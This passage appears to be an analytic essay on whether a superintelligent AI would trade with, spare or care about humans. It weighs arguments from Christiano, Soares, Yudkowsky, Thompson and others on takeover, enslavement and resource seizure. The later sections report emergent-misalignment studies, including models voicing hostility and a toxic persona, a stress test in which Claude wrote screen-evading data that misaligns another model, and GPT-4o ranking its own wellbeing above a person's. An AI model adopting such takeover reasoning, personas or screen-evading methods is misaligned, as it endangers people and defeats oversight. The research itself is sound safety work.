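People who doubt that AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that we would if we could talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, mend small cracks, drive off other insects and spy on people. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar, so she guesses that $5 a day would be generous pay. By her estimate, a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for that price, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour.

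People can take dirt and a few crumbs from ants by force, but not useful work. Grace concludes that we do not trade with ants because we cannot tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and that an AI would not have this problem with us. Both sides would gain if ants could understand even a message as simple as that leaving the kitchen would save their lives.

This is a good objection to the slogan, but Grace sees its limits. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can do. She allows that we could then be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if they could talk. She expects this to take time, though, and thinks AI might become very powerful while people still had a number of niche uses. She doesn't discuss one disadvantage of being able to communicate, which is that it would let an AI threaten people as well as offer them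 wages.

Cows are useful to us without any communication. In the *Transcript* of a question session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says that people keep cows because cows turn grass into meat, which we can't yet do ourselves. Natural selection designed the cow over a very long time, but he expects superintelligences to be better designers, in which case they would not need to keep any living thing for what its body can do.

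### How long an AI would need people

AI now depends completely on people, who run the power stations, mine the metals and repair the machines that make its chips. A Bankless listener thought this was a huge hole in Yudkowsky's argument, since an AI without hands would need someone to act for it. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would use human hands only until they had built it something faster, such as the tiny factories Drexler described. If such factories are impossible, the AI would probably have to wait for robots.

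Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that no longer has this dependence because it has enough robots, mines, factories and power stations to keep growing its own population even if every human died. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers this plausible within five to ten years. She debated the timing with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* She puts the chance that it happens within ten years at more than half, while Lee puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10%. His middle estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

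Cotra and Lee agree that the humanoid robots of 2026 are not very useful, although manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can heal cuts and work for decades. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out motor will not replace many workers. Lee has also seen robots spread slowly even when they work. Six years ago, after watching delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus, he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but they are still not everywhere.

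Making enough robots would also take time. Lee guesses that manufacturers would need 10 to 20 years after a good prototype to make between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would pass a total of 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. An AI that was much better at engineering than people might double production faster, or find a design that needed fewer robots.

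Much of the knowledge AI would need is not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to get the factories running again. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

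An AI could stop needing skilled or willing partners long before it stopped needing people's physical labor. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he hopes people would refuse to live like that. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a similar stage in which superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone.

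Cotra thinks a few thousand such workers might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs someone to do the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Lee is unsure of the total but suggests tens of millions, around 1% of the world's population or less. An AI's need for workers could therefore protect some people for a long time without protecting most of humanity.

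On either forecast, AI's need for human labor is a strong reason to doubt that a newly built AI would wipe people out at once, unless it could very quickly invent a replacement for that labor. It is a weaker reason to expect long-term safety. Kokotajlo points out that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligences would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so companies and governments have a strong incentive to end AI's dependence on people.

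### Taking, taxing and trading

Comparative advantage also assumes that each side is free to refuse. In Ricardo's model, a country that would lose by trading doesn't trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never had this choice, and describes a version of the model in which the dictator of England can conquer Portugal and order everyone there to make wine. The dictator should still give each country the work it is relatively best at, but whether the Portuguese benefit depends entirely on what he wants. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's example, Europeans in the Americas could have become richer by trading peacefully, but could sometimes become richer still by taking the land.

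In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson asks what an AI would do if it could take whatever it liked. His AI gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft, and people lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but people can move their production to a rival AI, the local one takes only part of their zinc so that they will stay.

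If people have nowhere to go, Thompson argues that a patient AI would still tax them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything produce less the next year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI can take 100 tonnes this year and then only 20 tonnes a year, or take 50 tonnes every year. Let δ be the value it puts on a tonne next year compared with a tonne now. Taxing is at least as good if

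50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 20δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.625. Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this kind of test easily, because software doesn't die of old age and has a long future to think about. He warns that attempts to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals might therefore backfire.

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take from people. They can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, because the AI cannot take what they have not produced. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. Otherwise it ignores them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. Even a patient AI might enslave people, though he expects it would provide food and healthcare if that made them more productive.

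All of this assumes that the AI would get less zinc after ruining the people who produce it. That assumption is reasonable while the AI needs human workers, but much less so once it has robots. Suppose that after taking everything, the AI can use robots to get 60 tonnes a year from the same mines, instead of the 20 it would get from impoverished people. Taxing people would then be the better choice only if δ were at least 1.25, meaning that the AI valued next year's zinc more than this year's. An AI without that preference would take the mines, however patient it was. A more patient AI would also be more likely to take people's land, because it would give more weight to the many years it could use it.

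Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the more they would offer. But an AI that wants nothing people make will not accept such a bribe, however large. If it wants their land, metal or energy, it can take these without a deal.

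## Whether an AI would care about people at least slightly

An AI that could gain nothing by trading with people might still spare them because it cared about them a little. Yudkowsky agrees in the *Transcript* of the Bankless question session that an AI would need to care only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare people. Half B, the claim that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, therefore has to rule out even very weak concern for them.

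In 2023, Paul Christiano argued in comments on two posts by Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?* and *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, that nobody can confidently rule out an AI caring about people at least slightly. He still considers AI dangerous. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that if development continues as fast as possible, an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He added that a takeover would end human self-determination even if people survived it. He disputes Soares and Yudkowsky's confidence that an AI in power would care too little about people to leave anyone alive.

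### The price of sparing people

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people. Most of the gain would come from expanding faster, because keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI down a little. He thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

A rough calculation supports his range. A probe travelling at almost the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. The expansion of the universe shortens that distance by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so an AI that waits a year loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, of everything it could ever reach. If it waits a month, it loses about one part in 66 billion.

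People spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's resources on creatures that can do nothing for them. Christiano puts a trillionth at about $100 a year. He is confident that people would collectively give more than a millionth, or $100 million a year, to protect what weak creatures want. He thinks they would also spend more than a trillionth on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

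Christiano uses "kindness" to mean giving some weight to what existing weak creatures want, and he measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on it. Someone who only likes the sight of cows in a field isn't being kind in this sense, because better-looking artificial cows could satisfy them. People kill cows for meat, but Christiano doesn't think they would do it for an arbitrarily small gain.

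He next argues that human preferences are a jumble, varying from person to person and within each person, and that if an AI acquires equally messy preferences, it has many chances to end up with a kind one. Suppose an AI has a million small preferences, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being kind. The chance that none of them is kind is about 1 in 22,000. But if each has a one in a billion chance, the chance that at least one is kind is only about 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

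Yudkowsky's argument that one of an AI's hundred goals would probably have no limit takes the same form. Anyone persuaded by it needs a reason to think that goals that include kindness are much rarer than unlimited ones, or that an AI's preferences are too closely related to count as separate chances.

Christiano concludes that we can't be nearly certain an AI would not care about people even slightly. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know of, and they have more than a millionth part of kindness, so predicting that an AI will have less than a trillionth means predicting that it will be at least a million times less kind. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would not care even slightly, but not a 90% chance.

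One commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* doubted that people have any special claim on an AI's generosity. The commenter imagined humanity begging GPT-100, a distant descendant of today's systems, to spare the Earth. GPT-100 replies that GPT-99 will then want an Earth too, and so will GPT-98 and all the rest. Yudkowsky makes the related point that if Bernard Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion purchases, probably without buying any particular thing you had in mind.

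Christiano does not think people would be a random item among the things an AI might care about, since they would have created it and dealt with it from the beginning. Sharing resources with other creatures would not necessarily leave people with too little, either. If an AI set aside a millionth of its resources for weak creatures and divided that equally among a thousand kinds, people would still get a billionth of the total.

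### Whether human kindness was an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares think Christiano's one example is misleading, because people became kind through a series of accidents. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they start with the example of wincing when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. They trace this to our ancestors' need to predict one another in order to tell friends from enemies. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor could use their own brain as a template for similar ones. They evolved a way to imagine being someone else, and this was never fully separate from their own feelings.

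An AI in training has no such brain to use, and no toes or nerves that signal pain, so it must build its model of people from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which can do the work of a human arm without blood. They also attribute human kindness partly to culture, including the role of Christian belief in ending slavery. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think such care is even less likely, by a wide margin, to arise spontaneously in an AI.

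The template argument is weaker for language models than for AI in general, because the same network predicts human writers and produces the model's own words and actions. Its model of people and its own behaviour may therefore rely on many of the same internal computations, though nobody has shown that this leads it to care about people. Yudkowsky told the Bankless audience that training on human writing offers "a distant glimmer of hope", because an AI that can predict people must understand something about them. However, the part of human thinking we call morality is not a separate, labelled piece of the AI's knowledge that developers could find and turn into its goal.

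Christiano had already answered an earlier version of the argument from accidents, in which Yudkowsky listed about ten features of human history that made us kind. For instance, our ancestors traded favours, usually lived among allies, and were not clever enough to track exactly who was related to whom. Christiano objected that a long list makes kindness look less like an accident, provided each feature adds some kindness of its own.

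Suppose that each of ten features independently has a 30% chance of appearing in some other kind of mind. The chance of a little kindness is about 97% if any one feature is enough for it, but about six in a million if it requires all ten together. Yudkowsky and Soares need something closer to the second case, and Christiano says they have given no reason to think the features work only in combination.

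Christiano also considers the objection that he is like a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole, since any species might expect to find its own quirks everywhere. He agrees that it would be a mistake to predict that AI will like art because people do. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would spare them, so people are not asking this merely because they happen to be kind.

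Another objection is that human kindness is only a misfiring of our care for babies and relatives. He answers that training could misfire in a similar way, because developers reward models for doing things people like and for seeming kind. He also doesn't accept that kindness results from the crude way in which a small genome has to specify a whole brain. Training is also crude, in different ways, and he has seen no convincing argument that only evolution's shortcuts lead to kindness. People can easily tell relatives from strangers and strong creatures from weak ones, yet they care a little about all of them.

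Christiano argues that even if developers do not know how to align AI at all, that tells us little about whether AI will turn out slightly kind by accident, because kindness evolved in people without anyone intending it.

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares considers a more specific hope, that an AI might come to care about others because genuine care is useful. People are good at spotting those who want to make deals but do not care about their partners, and such people do less well. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* similarly suggested training AIs in groups where cooperation is advantageous. Soares answers that caring is only one way to be a good partner, which happened to suit human brains. An AI could instead calculate when keeping a promise was worthwhile, and it would then have no reason to keep one to people who had become powerless.

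### Training that continues after an AI is smart

The objection Christiano finds most compelling is that evolution shaped human motives when our ancestors were not very good at reasoning. A general feeling of goodwill was a useful shortcut because they could not work out exactly when helping would be to their advantage. If evolution had kept selecting people strongly after they became clever, it might eventually have replaced the feeling with calculation. Developers do keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, so training might replace any such feeling in the AI.

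He answers that this matters only if kindness puts an AI at a disadvantage in training. It often would not, because people score the AI's work and prefer considerate behaviour. He agrees that kindness would disappear if developers trained an AI for long enough on tasks where being kind was a serious handicap. An AI that competes for customers or runs a military campaign might face many such tasks.

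If a weak impulse to be kind lowers an AI's score by only a billionth, training is unlikely to remove it because of that loss, but training would not do much to preserve it either. The impulse would be more likely to survive if it were part of a stronger habit that training rewards, such as paying attention to what a user wants.

Selection could continue through competition between AIs after developers had lost control. If AIs build their own successors, those that spend nothing on people might grow slightly faster and come to dominate. An AI that cared about people could keep up with its rivals by waiting until it was secure to act on that concern, but people might be dead by then. The AIs might also agree to stop competing before any of them had to destroy the Earth's climate to keep up.

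### Many ways to care a little

In his other main reply, Soares accepts that an AI might end up with some concern for something like people, and he told Christiano that he considers this moderately likely. He calls Christiano's version of kindness "pseudokindness", because the ordinary word has too many other connotations, and argues that most versions of it would not benefit people. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he writes that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

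On the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky compares an AI that cares about people slightly to a computer that usually runs DOS, a simple operating system from the 1980s, but occasionally runs Windows 11. Someone would still have to write all of Windows 11. The comparison is helpful if developers have to build care for people piece by piece. Christiano thinks some of that care may come from the training data and the way people score the results, in which case developers wouldn't have to build all of it themselves.

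*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to the 2025 book, gives the fullest version of Soares and Yudkowsky's argument. They distinguish two possibilities that people often confuse: an AI might have all human values but give them little weight, or it might have only some of those values. Christiano's hope requires something like the first, at least for the value of letting people have what they want. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that training would at best produce the second. To show how one missing value could spoil the rest, they imagine an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day for ever. They don't think this would actually happen.

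Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up the goal of "free people getting what they want" from its training data, as one preference among billions. People do acquire preferences this easily. The book includes a parable about aliens who care how many stones are in their nests, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that at least one reader will carry 41 stones indoors just to prove a point. They suspect that picking up preferences so readily is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure. Even if an AI shared this quirk and spent a billionth of the universe on the goal, the result would depend on how it interpreted the words. The table gives their examples of possible interpretations, with a judgement in the last column about who would survive.

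| How the AI understands its goal | What happens | Are people alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant every wish, within a small budget, without safeguards | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | No |
| Keep people apart, then grant each of them limited wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives | Many are, in a bad state |
| Build a small world that satisfies every apparent desire, including spite | Pain and cruelty fill the world | Yes |
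| Govern for ever by the values of the 2020s | People cannot act on what they learn later | Yes |
| Let people develop, but steer them towards the AI's own tastes | They become something they would have hated | Only in an altered form |
| Count nearly all living things equally as people | The AI builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals | Unclear |
| Copy people's brains into a simulation and leave them alone | The first to master it become permanent dictators | Only as copies |

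Yudkowsky and Soares present these examples as illustrations rather than predictions, and expect the truth to be stranger. The examples strongly support the claim that slight care would not be enough for a good future. They give weaker support to the claim that everyone would die, since people survive in several of them. None of the AIs in them is indifferent, so the examples illustrate a different danger from the one in Yudkowsky's line about atoms.

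Soares thinks that death is still the most likely result, partly because an AI's other preferences would interfere with its concern for people. Conservationists who could change anything would probably not keep nature exactly as it is. They might remove the mosquitoes that spread malaria, or at least give anaesthetic to animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that liked people might likewise want an altered version of them.

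In the exchange with Christiano, Soares says that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if he could instead spend the $5 on giving them what they want in a way that eventually led them to learn the meaning of friendship. An agent willing to spend a very small amount on existing creatures may therefore spend it on something similar that it likes better. A commenter who hates factory farming, and would spend a large share of their own money to end it, admitted they would be quite content with a future without chickens.

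Christiano replies that ordinary people who want to help a creature will change their approach if it strongly objects. He imagines a weaker alien species discussing whether humans will murder them all. One alien hopes humans will care just enough to let them live on a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is sure humans will remake their society in some way as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the first alien is more likely to be right, because ideas such as autonomy are a normal part of respecting what others want.

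Soares fears a subtler failure, in which the aliens like each change as it comes but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Giving power to those who are not yet wise enough to use it can ruin them without overriding any of their wishes. A commenter replied that a helper worried about such mistakes could leave the aliens alone.

Leaving people alone is a much easier idea to get right than giving them a wonderful future, and it would probably keep more of them alive than most attempts to improve them. An AI with a large industry would still have to make some effort to keep the Earth lit and cool, so it would have to care about what people need to stay alive, even if it had no opinion about how they should live.

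By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them, and he put the chance at 1 in 1,000 or more. He had not tried hard to measure his confidence in his overall view, and was unsure whether it was above 90%.

### What happens to care as an AI changes

Oliver Habryka, who also replied to Christiano, thinks that an AI might start with a recognisable form of kindness and lose it through reflection. He compares this to how people once cared about pleasing the gods of the sky and the harvest. Most of their descendants stopped caring because they no longer believed in those gods, not because they decided to be cruel to them. A superintelligence might similarly come to regard "what existing people want" as a confused idea.

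Another commenter objected that an AI with any kindness would foresee this and guide its own reflection towards something kind. Habryka answered that the process might not horrify the AI, because it would judge each step by its own changing standards. He is horrified by some of the conclusions that other people reach through moral reflection, though those people are not. So reflection could destroy an AI's concern for us. Christiano doubts that people would lose nearly all their kindness to existing creatures if they thought for longer. Neither he nor Habryka has direct evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

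Having more options could have a similar effect even if the AI's values stayed the same. For example, an AI that values receiving thank-you messages will be extremely helpful until it can write them itself. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. Good behaviour shows what an AI does with the options it has had, but people's survival may depend on what it would do if it could remake the world.

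Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, disputes the argument's requirement that developers get an AI to care about people in exactly the right way. He argues that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. His answer is more convincing while people can still limit what an AI can do than after a takeover, when nobody may be left who can give it instructions.

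A commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness should not also have a trillionth part of some nastier human trait, such as enjoying power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI could have preferences about people that conflict with their own. He was arguing only that it was unlikely to have no preference either way. His argument therefore counts more against indifference than for safety, because when sparing people requires little sacrifice, a tiny wish to hurt them could decide their fate as easily as a tiny wish to help them.

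### From a slight weight to a slight share

An AI that cares about people slightly, even in the right way, will not always give them even a small share of its resources. If you like coffee slightly more than tea and never tire of it, you will buy coffee every time and spend none of your drinks budget on tea.

For an AI, this depends on how much it values additional resources when it already has a great deal. In the earlier formula, U = G + wP, let G now depend on g, the number of galaxies the AI uses for its own goal, and let P again be 1 if people live and 0 if they die. With linear returns, each galaxy is worth as much to the AI as the one before, so

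U = g + wP.

Suppose that the AI can reach a billion galaxies and must give up one of them to spare people. If people die, its utility U is 1,000,000,000. If they live, U is 999,999,999 + w, where w is the value it places on their survival, measured in galaxies. The AI spares them only if w is greater than 1, so it must value their survival more than a whole galaxy, even though that galaxy is only a billionth of what it has. An AI that valued people as much as a million stars would let them die, because a galaxy like ours contains at least a hundred billion stars.

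With diminishing returns, each additional galaxy is worth less than the last. A standard way to represent this is with the natural logarithm:

U = ln(g) + wP.

The difference between ln(1,000,000,000) and ln(999,999,999) is about one billionth, so the AI would spare people for any w above about a billionth. For comparison, doubling the AI's number of galaxies would raise U by about 0.69.

The two values of w are in different units, so it is fairer to compare AIs that behave alike when they have few resources. Suppose that with only one galaxy's worth of resources, each AI would give up at most 1% of them to keep people alive.

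| | Linear returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Most it would give up when it has one galaxy | 0.01 galaxies | 0.01 galaxies |
| Most it would give up when it has a billion | 0.01 galaxies | 10 million galaxies |
| Cost of sparing people | 1 galaxy | 1 galaxy |
| Result | People die | People live |

The linear AI will give up a fixed amount of resources for people's survival, however rich it becomes, while the other will give up a fixed share of its wealth. Nobody could tell them apart by watching what they gave up when they had one galaxy. Once they are much richer, the linear AI would let everybody die, while the other would give up ten million times what is needed to save them.

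Both AIs always benefit from having more resources, so both satisfy premise 3 of half A. An AI that always wants more resources could therefore still spare people, if it cares about them slightly and values additional resources less the more it has.

Christiano measures kindness as a share of resources, which assumes something like the second case. He suggests thinking of a mind as an economy of smaller agents, some of them kind. If those agents divided a billion galaxies in proportion to their strength, and the kind ones had a millionth of the total strength, they would receive a thousand galaxies. An AI that instead adds everything up on one scale and chooses the highest total would devote nothing to kindness unless people were the best available use of at least one galaxy.

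Human behaviour offers some support for both models. People usually get less benefit from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, and many of the very rich give away part of their fortunes. But someone trying to save as many lives as possible will value the thousandth life as much as the first, and may refuse to spend anything on a less effective cause. A paperclip maximizer, as usually described, also has linear returns. Training might produce either kind of AI, or one that fits neither model.

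The cost may also be much greater than a billionth when the AI has to decide. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* distinguished between caring a little and caring enough. An AI might be willing to pay $1 for your survival, but your air, food and shelter could cost far more in an economy that was taking the Earth apart.

An AI with rivals might have to give up much more to spare people. Suppose that two equally large AIs each double their industry every month, and that one stops growing for a month to protect people. It will then be half the size of its rival, and its share of their combined industry will have fallen from a half to a third. If that share determines how much of the universe it eventually gets, it gives up a sixth of the universe by sparing people. An AI that cared only slightly would not give up that much under either formula. Christiano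 thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than an AI that did not care at all and killed people incidentally for resources.

### What each side would have to show

Christiano's argument makes it hard to be nearly certain that an AI would have no concern for people. To show that such concern would probably save people, defenders of the argument would need evidence that training makes an AI care at least somewhat about what actual people want, and not just produce considerate answers. The kindness or cruelty of existing models is relevant evidence, but those models have never had the option of replacing people with something the models might prefer. Defenders would also have to show that the concern would survive further training and reflection, that the AI would devote a share of its resources to it, and that no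 rival would make a short delay disastrous for the AI.

Soares and Yudkowsky have shown that care can go wrong in many ways, but listing those ways does not establish how often training would produce them. Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals applies here too. They need to explain why training on human writing and human approval would so rarely produce an AI that leaves people alone, when doing so might take few of its resources. If their explanation is that an AI would prefer edited people or better substitutes, they also need a reason to expect this preference to outweigh the objections of existing people.

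A direct test would be very difficult. Researchers would have to distinguish an AI that places no value on people's survival from one that would give up a billionth of its resources to preserve it. Any AI they could safely test would have far fewer resources than the one whose choice matters. At that smaller scale, an AI that values every additional unit of resources equally could behave exactly like one that values each additional unit less than the last.

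## What present AI systems show about care, indifference and hostility

Researchers can find out whether training on human writing produces anything like hatred or concern in AI models, and what those models do when a shortcut would harm somebody. They can't observe how a model able to rearrange the solar system would treat people, because no such model exists.

### Models that voice hatred

Some models do produce statements of hatred towards people, and training on a few thousand pieces of bad code can be enough to cause this. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned finished models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they continued the models' training on a small, specialised set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for coding help with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. When the researchers then asked the models about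 unrelated matters, some answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for AI to enslave humans.

The researchers counted such answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out this gap and reports every rate with the questions that produced it. The effect also varied across models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

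In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for vulnerable code for a security course. The code was nearly identical, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The models therefore seem to have learned less from the flaws than from what the flaws implied about whoever secretly added them to other people's programs.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect without bad code, by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, money and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also got the effect in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, even though a score conveys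 far less information than thousands of sample answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model.

### Villains learned from text

To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate patterns, some of which people can interpret. They compared the patterns in GPT-4o before and after the bad training. The pattern that most strongly controlled malicious answers was most active on web text in which morally questionable characters speak, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned models give malicious answers less often. In their written reasoning, the retrained versions of o3-mini sometimes named the part they were playing, such as a "bad boy persona" or "DAN", a character that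 users invented to get chatbots to ignore their rules.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such characters. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17 to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal patterns responsible for these answers. Many were blog posts, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters, with recurring themes of villainy, domination and abuse. The million documents were a stand-in for the models' real training data, which is not public.

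Models trained directly on these documents gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and in that case nearly a third of all answers were incoherent. Vetter and colleagues then had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Training on those raised the rate of misaligned answers to 10.4% in Google's Gemma 3, while most answers remained coherent. The rate was 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random documents. One possible interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already knows to the role of assistant, rather than creating a new one.

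Nadaf found further evidence that the character comes first. He had an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, process the same responses twice, with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless the first time and careful the second. The differences in the model's internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects, and he could add or remove them.

| Study | Model | What the researchers did | Misaligned answers |
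|---|---|---|---|
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, without the harmful training | Strengthened a pattern linked to "evil" assistants | Up to 62% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, after training on harmful medical advice | Strengthened a pattern linked to the assistant role | From 23% to 2% |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B, during training on bad advice | Removed the "reckless speaker" differences throughout | From 28% to 0% |
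| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B, without the harmful training | Added the same differences | Up to 45% |

The two studies used different questions and graders, so the rates are comparable only within a study.

This is good evidence that a villainous character can take over a model's answers, but much weaker evidence about how often that would happen by accident or how long it would last. When Nadaf removed the differences, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so he may have blocked more than a character. His models gave misaligned answers 2 to 5% of the time after training on insecure code and 4 to 8% after training on the educational version, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the phenomenon "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost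 at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the same model repeatedly.

Developers may not be able to prevent misalignment by screening their training data. In a stress test at Anthropic, reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write data that would pass a safety screen but still misalign a small research model. They let Claude practise against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. This fits the research on personas, since a story can convey a character without containing any harmful instructions.

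### Whether a villain's lines are hatred

One sign of real hostility is a willingness to give something up to hurt people, as an AI would if it diverted machines from useful work to torment humans. The experiments on emergent misalignment cannot detect this willingness because they mostly involve asking a model questions and grading its answers, and a model gives up nothing by writing that AI should enslave humanity.

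Several details suggest that the models were playing a role. Many of the other influential patterns that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o related to sarcasm and satire. Gemma 3 sometimes added a disclaimer that its cruel plans were hypothetical. GPT-4o's hostility was also easier to remove than a real grudge against humanity presumably would be. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

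But the fact that a model is playing a villain is reassuring only if the model has other aims. An actor who plays a poisoner uses fake poison because he doesn't want to hurt the rest of the cast. Nobody has shown that a language model has aims of its own apart from those of the characters it plays. If a model running a hospital's computers chose whatever a villain would choose, the patients would be no safer because it was playing a part. A model that stayed in character and kept giving up other things to hurt people would therefore count as hostile, whatever it felt.

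Language models pose a difficulty for Yudkowsky's original argument that an AI need not have the evolved machinery behind disgust and anger. They did not evolve as people did, but they learned to continue text by a great many angry and disgusted people, and a little further training can bring out such a character. They also learned from text by kind people. Training on text could therefore produce something that works like hatred or affection without the evolution that Yudkowsky thought each would need.

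The villains also seem to have different goals from those of a purely indifferent AI. Vetter and colleagues found that most of the patterns behind misaligned answers involved the pursuit of power and control. One steered model described "One world, one people, all worshipping me". A tyrant like that needs living subjects, but an AI that only wanted more computers would not.

### How models rank human lives

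It is harder to measure care, because almost any chatbot will tell a user that it values human life. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, approached the question indirectly. They gave models a long series of choices between two outcomes and looked for a set of values that would reproduce the answers. Their method treats the value of an outcome x as varying around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

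P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% when the averages are equal and approaches 100% as x pulls ahead. If a model chose at random or kept contradicting itself, no set of values would predict its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of larger and more capable models were more consistent.

"Utility Engineering" compared how much a model values lives in different countries by varying the number of people saved, N, and fitting a curve of the form U = a ln(N) + b for each country, where U is the value the model places on saving them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, the model values saving one person in the first country as much as saving ten in the second. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives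 in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan, though it might deny this ranking if asked. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

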